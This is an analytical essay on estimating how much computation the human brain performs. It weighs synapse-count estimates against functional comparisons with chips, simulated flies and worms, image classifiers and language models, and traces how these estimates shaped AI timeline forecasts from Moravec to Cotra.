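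At a clock speed of 1 MHz, one operation per transistor per tick comes to 3.5×10^9 operations per second. The chip completes at most one simple instruction per tick, or a million per second, so the count is at least 3,500 times too high as a measure of its useful work. But it is too low for reproducing the chip's components. The emulation in Carlsmith's example took about a million ticks of a modern computer for each tick of the 6502, or nearly 300 per transistor, though a more efficient program would presumably need fewer.

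The functional method is also hard to apply to this chip. To estimate the chip's computing power from a separate program that plays *Donkey Kong*, one would need to know what share of the 6502 the game uses. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. The other 385 were needed by some of the games but not others, because they belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that the games use differently. No part of the chip is dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, so there is no natural way to say what share of the chip the game uses.

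Recording the chip's activity was no more helpful. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording picked out had a direct role in setting it. Neuroscientists use similar evidence to work out what V1 neurons do, and Carlsmith considered using it to estimate how much of V1 an image classifier replaces. These results from the chip suggest that such estimates could be badly wrong.

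Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Brains are analogue, far slower and far more parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brain areas may also be more specialised than parts of a chip. Most importantly for FLOP/s estimates, a transistor is only a tiny part of the circuit that performs one floating-point operation, whereas the arrival of a spike at a synapse resembles an addition. Counting synapses should therefore produce a smaller error than counting transistors, although nobody can say how much smaller.

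Image classifiers give a rough limit on how much too high a synapse-based estimate could be. If an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s were too high by the V100's factor of 200,000, the brain's useful computation would be only 5×10^9 FLOP/s. That is half of what it takes to run EfficientNet-B2 at ten images per second, and the brain does much more than classify images. An error that large is possible only if today's classifiers are also extremely inefficient. A hundredfold error is much more plausible, and the comparison with chips can't rule it out.

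### Simulating a fly

Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from that map, with 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons that gradually lose the charge they have built up. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neurotransmitter the sending neuron probably uses. The only adjustable number is the size of a single synapse's effect.

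When the researchers activated the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed this. Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% were right. Many were easy to get right because they concerned cell types that don't trigger feeding movements. Without the experiment on those cell types, the figure is 84%.

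The model makes its predictions with very simple neurons and synapses, which supports the low end of the synapse-based range. But it covers only a few short routes from sensation to movement, too few to keep a fly alive for long. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so it does poorly on circuits that depend on constant inhibition. It also leaves out gap junctions, long-range neuropeptides and the animal's internal state, and its connections never change.

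Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) came closer to combining the two methods in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, copied from the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The wiring map doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong each type of synapse is, so they found values for these 734 unknowns by training the network to estimate movement in videos. The resulting network has the fly circuit's wiring and performs a task that the circuit is thought to perform.

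They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion. Versions with the right wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted responses to light and dark well, but they predicted responses to direction poorly, so predicting direction also required training on the task.

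Most neurons in this pathway don't spike, so the network recalculates every connection at each time step. At two FLOP per connection and 100 to 1,000 steps per second, that would take about 3×10^8 to 3×10^9 FLOP/s. If each of the 50 million synapses in the fly's brain receives one spike per second, and each spike counts as one FLOP, the total is only 5×10^7 FLOP/s. A program may therefore need more computation for part of the visual system than a simple spike count gives for the entire brain.

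### What the fly simulations cost to run

Shiu's model originally ran on ordinary processors at between a fourteenth and about a quarter of a real fly's speed. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, moved it to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for networks of spiking neurons. They reduced the model's 50 million synapses to 15 million connections by merging all the synapses between any two neurons. The chips ran the model almost 20 times faster than real time when few neurons were firing, but nearly six times slower than real time when many were. One would expect this if most of the computing work comes from delivering spikes.

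Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, then fitted a larger model on one low-cost programmable chip. The model covers the fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. In 2,000 tests, the chip simulated each tenth of a second of activity in 0.087 seconds on average and 0.093 at most. The chip fell slightly behind real time when very bright images kept many neurons firing.

The simulation updates every neuron 10,000 times per second, and its equations take about ten arithmetic operations per update:

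166,700 neurons × 10 operations × 10,000 updates per second = 1.7×10^10 operations per second

If each connection carried one spike per second, delivering the spikes would take only 2.6×10^7 additions. Almost all the arithmetic goes into checking whether neurons should fire, which the simplest synapse-based calculation leaves out. Applying the same update rule to 10^11 human neurons would take 10^16 operations per second. This is within Carlsmith's range, but a hundred times the estimate from counting one FLOP per spike. Longer time steps would reduce the number of operations, if the simulation still worked with them.

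The main obstacle, however, was memory rather than arithmetic. The chip's fast memory couldn't hold the neurons' voltages and other changing values, and external memory was too slow to update them all at every step. Ye solved this by storing each neuron's state in 24 bits instead of 41. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* also lists memory and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

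Ye's test of the smaller format also shows that many spikes can change with little effect on performance. The simulated fly looked at handwritten digits, and a separate program learned to identify them from the activity of 554 neurons. With the smaller format, only 42% of spikes matched those in the 41-bit version, but the program gave the same answers for all 10,000 test images. A cruder 24-bit format lost 63% of the spikes and changed 987 answers, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.8%.

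A simple classifier can do about as well on the digit test using the pixels directly, so the test barely depends on what the fly's brain contributes. For that reason, I don't think this shows that most of a fly's spikes are unnecessary. To learn how much detail a fly needs, researchers would have to test the simulation on things that flies do.

### The worm that still doesn't work

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 6,700 synapses, so it should be much easier to simulate. Most of its neurons don't spike, so suppose a program updates every synapse once a millisecond, at 1 to 100 FLOP per update. This takes about 7×10^6 to 7×10^8 FLOP/s, and a V100 could perform more than 100,000 times as many.

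Even so, Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Some models with simulated bodies have since reproduced particular behaviours. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* sets a higher standard. A simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real one would, and it should keep behaving like a worm over time instead of accumulating errors.

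Researchers mostly lack the data to apply both methods to the same brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single cells, and that even for worms and flies the available data are scarce and incomplete. Wiring maps also miss chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings showing that the worm's wiring poorly predicts how activity spreads through its neurons, probably because of such signals.

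This fits Marblestone's view that the failure to simulate the worm isn't a sign of hidden computation. Even if the models need slow chemical signals, the extra computation is probably small. But the worm does show that a synapse-based estimate can allow for more than enough computing power while nobody knows what program to run.

### Language models

A language model does whole tasks that people do, so we can compare its running cost with the brain's directly. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The cost is therefore about two FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. At 50 tokens per second:

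2 FLOP × 3.7×10^10 active parameters × 50 tokens per second = 3.7×10^12 FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier text, and that work grows as the text gets longer. But 50 tokens per second is much faster than anyone talks. At four tokens per second, close to normal speech, the model would need only 3×10^11 FLOP/s.

By late 2026, large open-weight models can write and debug software, translate between languages, and solve mathematics problems that most people couldn't attempt. Their parameters store far more facts than any one person knows. But a model that handles only text can't follow a moving scene or keep a body balanced. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't get permanently better at a job by doing it. It is also less reliable on long, open-ended work than on problems with checkable answers.

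Even at 50 tokens per second, the model uses less than half of the 10^13 FLOP/s at the bottom of the synapse-based range. Someone who thinks a brain needs more than 10^15 FLOP/s has to believe that the things people can do and the model can't would take more than 270 times as much computation as the model uses now. That could be true, since seeing, moving and learning occupy much of the brain, but it is harder to believe that the verbal and mathematical work the model already does would need that much.

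The model looks smaller than this when its parameters are compared with the brain's synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or roughly 150 to 1,500 for each of the model's 671 billion parameters. But a synapse receives a spike only 0.1 to 1 times per second, while the model uses 37 billion parameters 50 times per second. The brain's synapses therefore receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second in total, compared with about 2×10^12 parameter uses per second in the model, so the gap at the low end is only about fivefold.

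Neither comparison shows how much of a brain's work the model does. The model can't land on a ceiling as a fruit fly can, even though it has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the fly has synapses.

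## How much independent support the overlap gives

Two estimates that agree support each other only if a mistake in one would not have caused the same mistake in the other. In the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that atoms existed, the physicist Jean Perrin used this kind of agreement to argue that they did. He estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, by measuring how far tiny grains drift in water and how quickly they thin out with height. He then compared his results with figures calculated from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, the light from hot bodies and the decay of radium. His 1913 book *Les Atomes* lists more than a dozen values, nearly all between 6×10^23 and 7.5×10^23. A mistake about how grains move in water wouldn't affect a count of the helium atoms that radium gives off, so the values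 were unlikely to agree unless molecules existed.

The philosopher William Wimsatt called this kind of agreement robustness in a 1981 essay, and warned that it can be an illusion. One of his examples was a set of mathematical models in evolutionary biology, all of which showed that natural selection between groups of animals is weak. The biologist Michael Wade had found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that produced this result, so more models with the same assumptions would not have strengthened the evidence for it.

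Jonah Schupbach, another philosopher, proposed in 2018 that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more pollen couldn't rule that out, but seeing powdered rock jiggle the same way did.

Repeating a synapse-based calculation can't expose a false assumption about neurons, because the assumption would push every estimate that relied on it in the same direction. Repetition can be more useful when a bad instrument gives random answers, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assumed in a 2003 model. They showed that if nobody knows whether an instrument works, several matching readings from it can sometimes be more convincing than matching readings from different instruments, because the matches are themselves a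 sign that it works.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. Suppose two estimates are equally uncertain, each with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of σ. The variance of their average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is σ²(1 + *r*)/2. The average of *n* unrelated estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting these equal shows how many unrelated estimates the pair is worth:

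*n* = 2/(1 + *r*)

Two estimates with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much support as 1.33 uncorrelated ones. At a correlation of 0.8, they provide as much as 1.11, and at 1 the second estimate adds nothing.

Adding more estimates of the same kind helps little. If every pair of *k* estimates has correlation *r*, together they are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) uncorrelated ones, which never exceeds 1/*r*. Carlsmith lists nine earlier authors who multiplied synapses by firing rates, and warns that a flaw in that shared approach would undermine all their estimates. If the correlation between those estimates were 0.8, all nine together would be worth only about 1.2 uncorrelated ones.

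The two methods are probably not equally uncertain either. Suppose the synapse-based estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and the functional estimate one of 2.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The weight on the functional estimate that makes the combined error smallest is:

(1.5² − 0.6 × 1.5 × 2.5) / (1.5² + 2.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 2.5) = 0/4 = 0

With these numbers, the best combined estimate gives the functional estimate no weight. If the errors were unrelated, the functional estimate would get a weight of 26%, and using it would reduce the standard deviation from 1.5 to about 1.3. If the correlation were above 0.6, the best weight would be negative. A functional estimate well above the synapse-based one would then suggest that both were too high, so the combined estimate would be lower than either.

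These inputs are illustrative, because nobody can measure the correlation between the methods' errors while the right answer is unknown. But the calculation shows how little of its error a noisier method has to share with a better one before including it in an average stops helping.

Shared errors also make a close match less surprising. With the same standard deviations, and both methods right on average, the two estimates would fall within a factor of ten of each other 27% of the time if their errors were unrelated and 38% of the time if the correlation were 0.6.

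Two methods can share some errors and not others, and a single correlation doesn't show which. A functional estimate that adds nothing to an average might still expose a particular mistake in a synapse-based estimate, so it helps to know which mistakes the methods have in common.

### What the two methods share

Both methods use cell counts, but this matters less than one might expect. Carlsmith relies on a count of 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, so an error there would barely change either estimate. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten. An error in it would also affect a retina estimate scaled up by synapses, but not the visual-cortex estimate, which uses neurons. The uncertain number of neurons in V1 affects only the functional estimate.

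Familiar figures can still be badly wrong. Scientists long repeated that the brain has ten glial cells (non-neuronal cells) for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio near one to one.

A more serious overlap is the premise that simple units are enough. A synapse-based estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s assumes that a neuron does something like adding up its inputs and firing or not depending on the total. Carlsmith takes this assumption seriously partly because artificial neural networks succeed with units that do little more than that. The units' exact response also seems not to matter much, since engineers can swap one non-linear function for another. But the visual-cortex estimate starts from the success of those same networks. Anyone who cites image classifiers as evidence for simple neurons, and then cites the visual-cortex estimate as separate confirmation, counts some of the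 same evidence twice.

The functional method relies on machines with simple units that already do a job, so it doesn't have to assume that neurons are simple. Extending the result to jobs no machine has done does require that assumption, which the synapse-based method also makes. If planning or learning needs something that simple units can't supply without a lot of computation, both estimates will be too low.

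Marblestone thought it very unlikely that neuroscience is based on a mistake this basic. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he describes as fairly solid the view that neurons are modular units without an extreme amount of computation inside each cell. He also thought there was a substantial probability that his own estimates reflected some basic confusion.

Some people also contributed to both methods. Amodei suggested counting one FLOP for each spike through a synapse and comparing image classifiers with V1. The V1 comparison was partly inspired by Drexler's work, so Carlsmith's functional estimate isn't independent of Drexler's either. Pearlmutter, who thought firing decisions would add almost nothing to the synapse-based total, also vouched for Moravec's figures on robot vision.

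When Carlsmith guessed how much of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces, and how much more computation human-level recognition would take, he already had a synapse-based range to compare the result with. That range could have influenced his guesses even if he acted in good faith. Physicists have had the same problem with far better data. Richard Feynman described how published values for the electron's charge moved only gradually away from Robert Millikan's early figure, which was slightly too low. Experimenters who got a result far above Millikan's looked for something wrong with it, and looked less hard when the result was close. A fairer test would be to ask vision researchers to make both guesses before they see any synapse-based figure.

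The two methods can give different results even when the same author uses both. Merkle's 1989 paper has a synapse-based estimate of 10^16 operations per second and a retina-based one of 10^12 to 10^14, which is a hundred to ten thousand times lower. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed up to 10^19 calculations per second for simulating a person's brain at the level of its synapses, but his functional estimates were 10^14 and 10^15. He meant the larger figure as an upper bound, but the gap still shows that he made no great effort to make the methods agree.

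### Starting from what machines can do

A functional estimate can only start from a task that a machine already does. If some of the brain's tasks take far more computation than the rest, engineers will probably succeed with the less demanding ones first, and estimates based on those tasks will be too low for the whole brain.

The error could be large. Suppose 90% of the brain's neurons each need one unit of computation, and the other 10% each need 1,000 units. The average is about 101 units per neuron, so scaling up from a region in the 90% would give an answer about 100 times too low, even with a perfect machine and a perfect count of neurons.

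A similar selection effect could bias synapse-based estimates. Carlsmith points out that success in capturing some circuits with simple models is a poor reason to expect success with the rest, if the rest haven't been captured because they are too complex for such models. Selection would then lower both methods' estimates together, making their agreement uninformative.

Marblestone responds in Open Philanthropy's notes that researchers understand the retina, the cochlea and the spinal cord because they can access their inputs and outputs, not because they tested simple models throughout the brain and found that the models worked only there. Circuits deeper in the brain also have more complicated wiring, so explaining them may require a different kind of theory without implying more computation per neuron.

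This is a good defence of simple neuron models but a weaker one of functional estimates, because engineers tried to automate many kinds of work and succeeded with some long before others. The selection problem is less serious now that machines do much more than label pictures. As the comparison with language models showed, a program using less than 10^13 FLOP/s can write software and solve hard mathematics problems. It remains a concern for work that machines still do badly, such as learning continuously from experience.

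### What hidden complexity would predict

The best argument that the functional method adds real support starts from the possibility that a synapse-based estimate might be far too low because neurons do a lot of useful computation that counting only a few operations per spike would miss. If so, it should be hard for a machine to do the neurons' work with little computation.

Suppose the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s. V1 has about 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of V1 would use 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. But an image classifier that arguably does comparable work uses 10^10 FLOP/s when running at human speed.

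| If the whole brain needs | 1% of V1 accounts for | Compared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 3×10^10 to 3×10^11 | 3 to 30 times as much |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 3×10^12 to 3×10^13 | 300 to 3,000 times |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 3×10^14 to 3×10^15 | 30,000 to 300,000 times |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 | 3 million to 30 million times |

Carlsmith allows at most a factor of 1,000 for the ways in which people outperform the classifier. That roughly accounts for the gap at 10^17, but at 10^21 it leaves a further factor of 3,000 to 30,000 unexplained. Divided among 10^11 neurons, 10^21 FLOP/s would give each neuron 10^10 FLOP/s, as much as the entire classifier.

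This is the kind of variety Schupbach's test requires. Counting synapses more carefully can't reveal computation that the count leaves out, but a machine that does the same job with little computing power is evidence that the job doesn't need that computation.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. If neurons do a lot of hidden computation, matching their work takes a lot of computation.
2. The classifier does work comparable to that of at least 1% of V1.
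3. Fully human-level recognition wouldn't take vastly more computation than the classifier uses.
4. Neurons in V1 are reasonably typical of the brain.

Complexity that doesn't matter to the task is a harmless exception to the premise about hidden computation. For example, Marblestone thought that much of the neurons' chemistry in the crab's stomach circuit helps each animal find one of the many settings that work. A program could leave that chemistry out, so the synapse-based budget would still be enough.

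Learning is a more troublesome exception, because the classifier stops learning once it has been trained. Marblestone suggested in Open Philanthropy's notes that continuous learning might be the hard task that requires so many neurons, and that a program might reproduce what the brain has already learned with much less computation. In that case, a fixed classifier would need little computation even if V1's neurons did a lot of necessary computation, because the classifier doesn't have to keep learning.

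One of Carlsmith's largest uncertainties is how much computation learning could require. Most of the learning rules he considered fit within his range. The clearest exception is second-order gradient descent, which adjusts a network using the curvature of its error as well as the slope. The computation for each step grows much faster than the network, so it would be enormous for a network the size of a brain. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain learns this way, and Marblestone had never seen a proposal for how it could.

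Energy use also hints that learning adds only a modest amount of computation. Lennie estimates that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to firing spikes and keeping neurons ready to fire, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total. But it may not be proportional, since a process that uses very little energy can take a lot of computation to simulate.

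The weakest point is the assumption that the classifier's work is comparable to 1% of V1's. The wheelbarrow problem applies fully here, and Marblestone made it more concrete by suggesting that V1 might be building a model of how the world changes from one moment to the next, predicting future rewards, or revising its interpretation of a scene over several rounds. He considered any estimate from such a comparison highly uncertain.

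Carlsmith replies that the share can't be tiny. Researchers can see parallels between classifiers and the visual cortex using brain scanners and electrodes, so the shared work should take up enough of the cortex to be noticeable. That's a reasonable argument against a share of one billionth, but a much less convincing one for 1%, because a small signal that affects many neurons would be noticeable too.

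The human-level premise is also uncertain, since nobody knows how much computation it would take to make a classifier as hard to fool as a person. Two smaller errors could together account for the additional factor of 3,000. The gap at the low end would close if human-level recognition took 30 times more computation than Carlsmith allowed and the classifier's work corresponded to a hundredth of the share he assumed. At 10^19 FLOP/s, the gap left after his largest correction is only a factor of 30 to 300, so one of those errors might be enough.

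The visual cortex is a better test than the retina of whether the neurons are typical. Much of the evidence for complicated computation in dendrites comes from the long upper branch of the cortex's pyramidal cells, which V1 has and the retina lacks. A program that did all the retina's work with little compute therefore wouldn't tell us whether pyramidal cells need models that take much more.

Marblestone was nevertheless somewhat reassured that both neuron models and deep networks had succeeded in predicting the retina's output, which he thought counted against any mysterious computation inside its cells. But those deep networks also produced the highest functional estimates, so their success is stronger evidence that ordinary models can reproduce what the retina does than that they can do so with little compute.

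A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose that, if the comparison with V1 makes sense, a classifier this cheap is ten times as likely to exist if the brain needs around 10^15 FLOP/s as if it needs 10^21. Suppose also that there is only a 50% chance that the comparison makes sense, and that otherwise the classifier is equally likely to exist either way. The evidence then favours the lower figure by a factor of:

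1/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.8

Someone who had given the higher figure a 20% chance and the lower one 80% should reduce the higher figure's chance to about 12%. These probabilities are invented, but doubt about whether the comparison makes sense limits the result whatever the other numbers are. Even if the low-compute classifier were impossible at 10^21 whenever the comparison made sense, the factor would rise only to 2. Carlsmith concludes that the visual cortex weakly suggests his range is "not way too low", which seems about right.

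### Why the argument works in only one direction

None of this is evidence that the range isn't too high. Suppose the brain's work needs only 10^12 FLOP/s. Then 1% of V1 would account for 3×10^7 to 3×10^8 FLOP/s, and the classifier would use about 30 to 300 times more. That gap wouldn't show that 10^12 is too low, because the classifier might just be inefficient.

Both methods could also overstate how much computation is needed. Brains had to evolve from earlier brains, grow from a single egg, and run on very little energy, using slow, unreliable cells. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify 10^14 synapses one by one. Carlsmith thinks such constraints may explain a good deal of how the brain is organised, and that an engineer without them might need much less computation. Today's neural networks face different constraints, but they may be wasteful too, because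 engineers adjust huge numbers of weights until the network works, with little understanding of what most of those weights do. If both brains and networks are wasteful, the two estimates could match closely and both be far above the computation the brain's tasks require.

Evidence that the range is too high has to come from elsewhere, and people missing large parts of their brains provide a little. Some people are born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 69 billion neurons, and a few reportedly have only mild problems. In a study of people who had a hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points between surgery and follow-up in 34 of 53 patients. Carlsmith didn't lower his estimate in response to such cases, because he wants it to cover every task the brain can do, and neurosurgery or calligraphy may well need the missing parts.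 Halving the estimate would make little difference anyway, since the range spans four orders of magnitude.

### The energy limit

The brain's energy use gives a more independent check. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules per second:

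20 ÷ (3×10^-21) = 7×10^21 bits erased per second, at most

An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and returns one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least eight bits. A computer running on the brain's energy could therefore perform at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Current multiplier circuits erase about 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to 10^19 per second.

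These aren't strict limits on how much computation it takes to match a brain, because a brain might compute without erasing much. In theory, a machine can perform any calculation while erasing almost no bits, as long as it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, reproducing its work could take more FLOPs than these limits.

Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted this. The physicist Jess Riedel argued that perception consists largely of throwing information away. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, but the person only needs to know whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. The brain also seems to waste far too much energy to be working near the physical minimum. One spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times *kT* and carries very little information.

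Christiano gave a tighter figure, 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which he thought would be enough to match the brain. The brain can use at most about 2×10^20 molecules of ATP, its energy supply, per second, and he was very confident that it would need at least ten of them to get as much useful computation as one FLOP provides. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was less sure, and thought some processes in the brain might waste almost no energy.

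This method doesn't use synapse counts or image classifiers. Like Lennie's estimate of firing rates, it uses the brain's power consumption, but published figures for that differ only by about a factor of two. Carlsmith counts the method as an independent source of evidence because many of its arguments would still hold if the other methods were wrong about neurons. However, his confidence in the limit is less independent than the physics, because he bases it partly on the lower numbers from the other methods. Treating his confidence as separate evidence would therefore count those methods twice.

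The energy limit is most useful against the highest estimates. Scaling up Beniaguev's result by giving every neuron its own seven-layer network takes 2×10^21 FLOP/s. If neurons did that arithmetic as ordinary 8-bit operations, they would erase at least 1.6×10^22 bits per second, more than twice what the brain's energy allows. Either neurons compute extraordinarily efficiently, or the network does far more arithmetic than a real neuron does. But the energy limit allows any figure up to about 10^21 FLOP/s, including 10^18 or 10^19, where the argument from image classifiers is also weak.

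### Communication inside the brain

The communication method uses the relative speeds at which brains and computers move information to guess their relative computing speeds. Assuming that each spike carries about ten bits, Christiano estimated that the brain sends roughly 10^11 bytes per second to nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 chip moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3×10^11 to other chips, which is 10 times the brain's rate over short distances and 300 times its rate over long ones. If computation follows the same pattern, the brain does no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

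The reasoning is that a designer who is good at one thing is probably about as good at another. Carlsmith compares it to judging a baker's cheesecake filling by the crust. This is a fair guess without other evidence, but other comparisons between brains and chips give very different answers. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. Comparing memory instead of communication raises the estimate by a factor of at least 3,000.

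Christiano's figures also aren't entirely independent of the synapse-based method. If 10^11 neurons each fire once per second and each spike carries ten bits, they send about 10^11 bytes per second, which is his short-distance figure. A mistake about firing rates would affect both estimates.

The AI Impacts version has even more in common with the synapse-based estimates. It measures communication in traversed edges per second, a benchmark for how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. AI Impacts treated each neuron as a point in the network, each synapse as a link, and each spike through a synapse as one step along a link. The brain's score, 2×10^13 to 6×10^14, is therefore its estimated number of spikes through synapses per second. Multiplying by the 500 to 600 FLOP per step typical of supercomputers gives 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. This is a synapse-based estimate with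 a different number of FLOP per spike, so it would be surprising if it differed greatly from the others.

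## How AI timeline forecasts have weighted the two methods

Most forecasters have based their estimate of the brain's computing power on one method and used the other to bound or support it. They have rarely averaged the two. Early forecasts relied more on the functional method, which starts from machines that do part of a brain's work. By 2020 the central estimate came from counting synapses, and some of the newest forecasts don't use a brain estimate.

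### Dating the hardware

Early forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict when a machine that powerful would become available. The best-known examples are Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and Ray Kurzweil's books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

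| Forecast | Operations per second | Source of the figure | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neurons | $1,000 computer | 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | Cheap computers | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Moravec's retina estimate | Leading supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
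| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Synapse count | Leading supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | Synapse count | Low-cost neural-network hardware | 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Simulated brain regions, plus a margin | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's processing power entirely on the retina, and used synapses only to estimate memory, at about one byte each. His 1998 processing estimate was ten times higher than his earlier one, but he expected cheap machines to reach it a little sooner than he had once predicted for the lower figure, because computers had been improving faster. As Carlsmith notes, Moravec told the economist Robin Hanson that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

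Bostrom used both methods and estimated a date for each result. He treated 10^14 operations per second as roughly what a well-optimised program would need and 10^17 as enough for a less efficient one, which is a sensible way to combine two estimates of how much computing would be enough. The thousandfold difference put the date for the higher figure 10 to 15 years after the date for the lower one. Most of that difference came from the high firing rate he assumed.

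Kurzweil changed methods between his 1999 and 2005 books. In the first, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the second, he relied on simulations of the cerebellum and the auditory system, which suggested 10^14 or 10^15 calculations per second, but adopted 10^16 to be conservative. This margin put his new estimate within a factor of two of the 1999 synapse-based figure, so his forecast date hardly changed. He also devoted a chapter to how people would develop the software, and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

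The supercomputer BlueGene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005 and Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, both within the date ranges Bostrom had forecast for the hardware. Neither machine had a program that could do what a brain does. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that forecasts of this kind had tended to place human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She said they had underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program once a big enough computer existed.

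### Carlsmith's weights

Carlsmith's 2020 study estimated the brain's computing power but did not forecast when AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate as an input to Cotra's timeline forecast, which would add the computation needed for training, so Carlsmith measured everything in FLOP/s.

He gave most weight to the synapse-based range. He gave less to the functional estimates because nobody knows how much computation it would take to replicate the chosen functions fully, what the relevant part of the visual cortex is doing, or how much the retina's differences from the rest of the brain matter. He used the visual-cortex estimates only as a weak check that the synapse-based range wasn't much too low.

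Carlsmith described these weights in words. He didn't assign each method a percentage or use a formula to reach his conclusions. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, mostly for reasons that concern synapses and neurons. He also draws on the energy limit when he gives a chance of less than 10% that those tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Someone could accept both judgements and put the chance that 10^15 is enough at 55% or at 85%. His median of about 10^15 applies only to the type of brain model that best fitted the evidence he had studied most. He declined to give a median for the least computation that would perform the brain's tasks, because that would require answering questions about how efficient an artificial system could be. Cotra had to answer some of those questions.

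### From a brain to a transformative model

Cotra wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As a stand-in, she estimated when a developer could afford to train one model that would have that effect if it were copied and used widely. She first turned Carlsmith's findings into a probability distribution for the brain's computing power.

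She used a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve over exponents, and centred it on 10^15 FLOP/s. She told Filan that she based the centre on synapses firing about once a second and performing 1 to 10 FLOP each time. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, with 10^15 in the middle. She added that processing inside neurons shouldn't dominate, because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, though a program that updates its neurons every millisecond could cancel out that difference.

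The functional method supplied no part of this central figure. It mattered only through Carlsmith's weak check.

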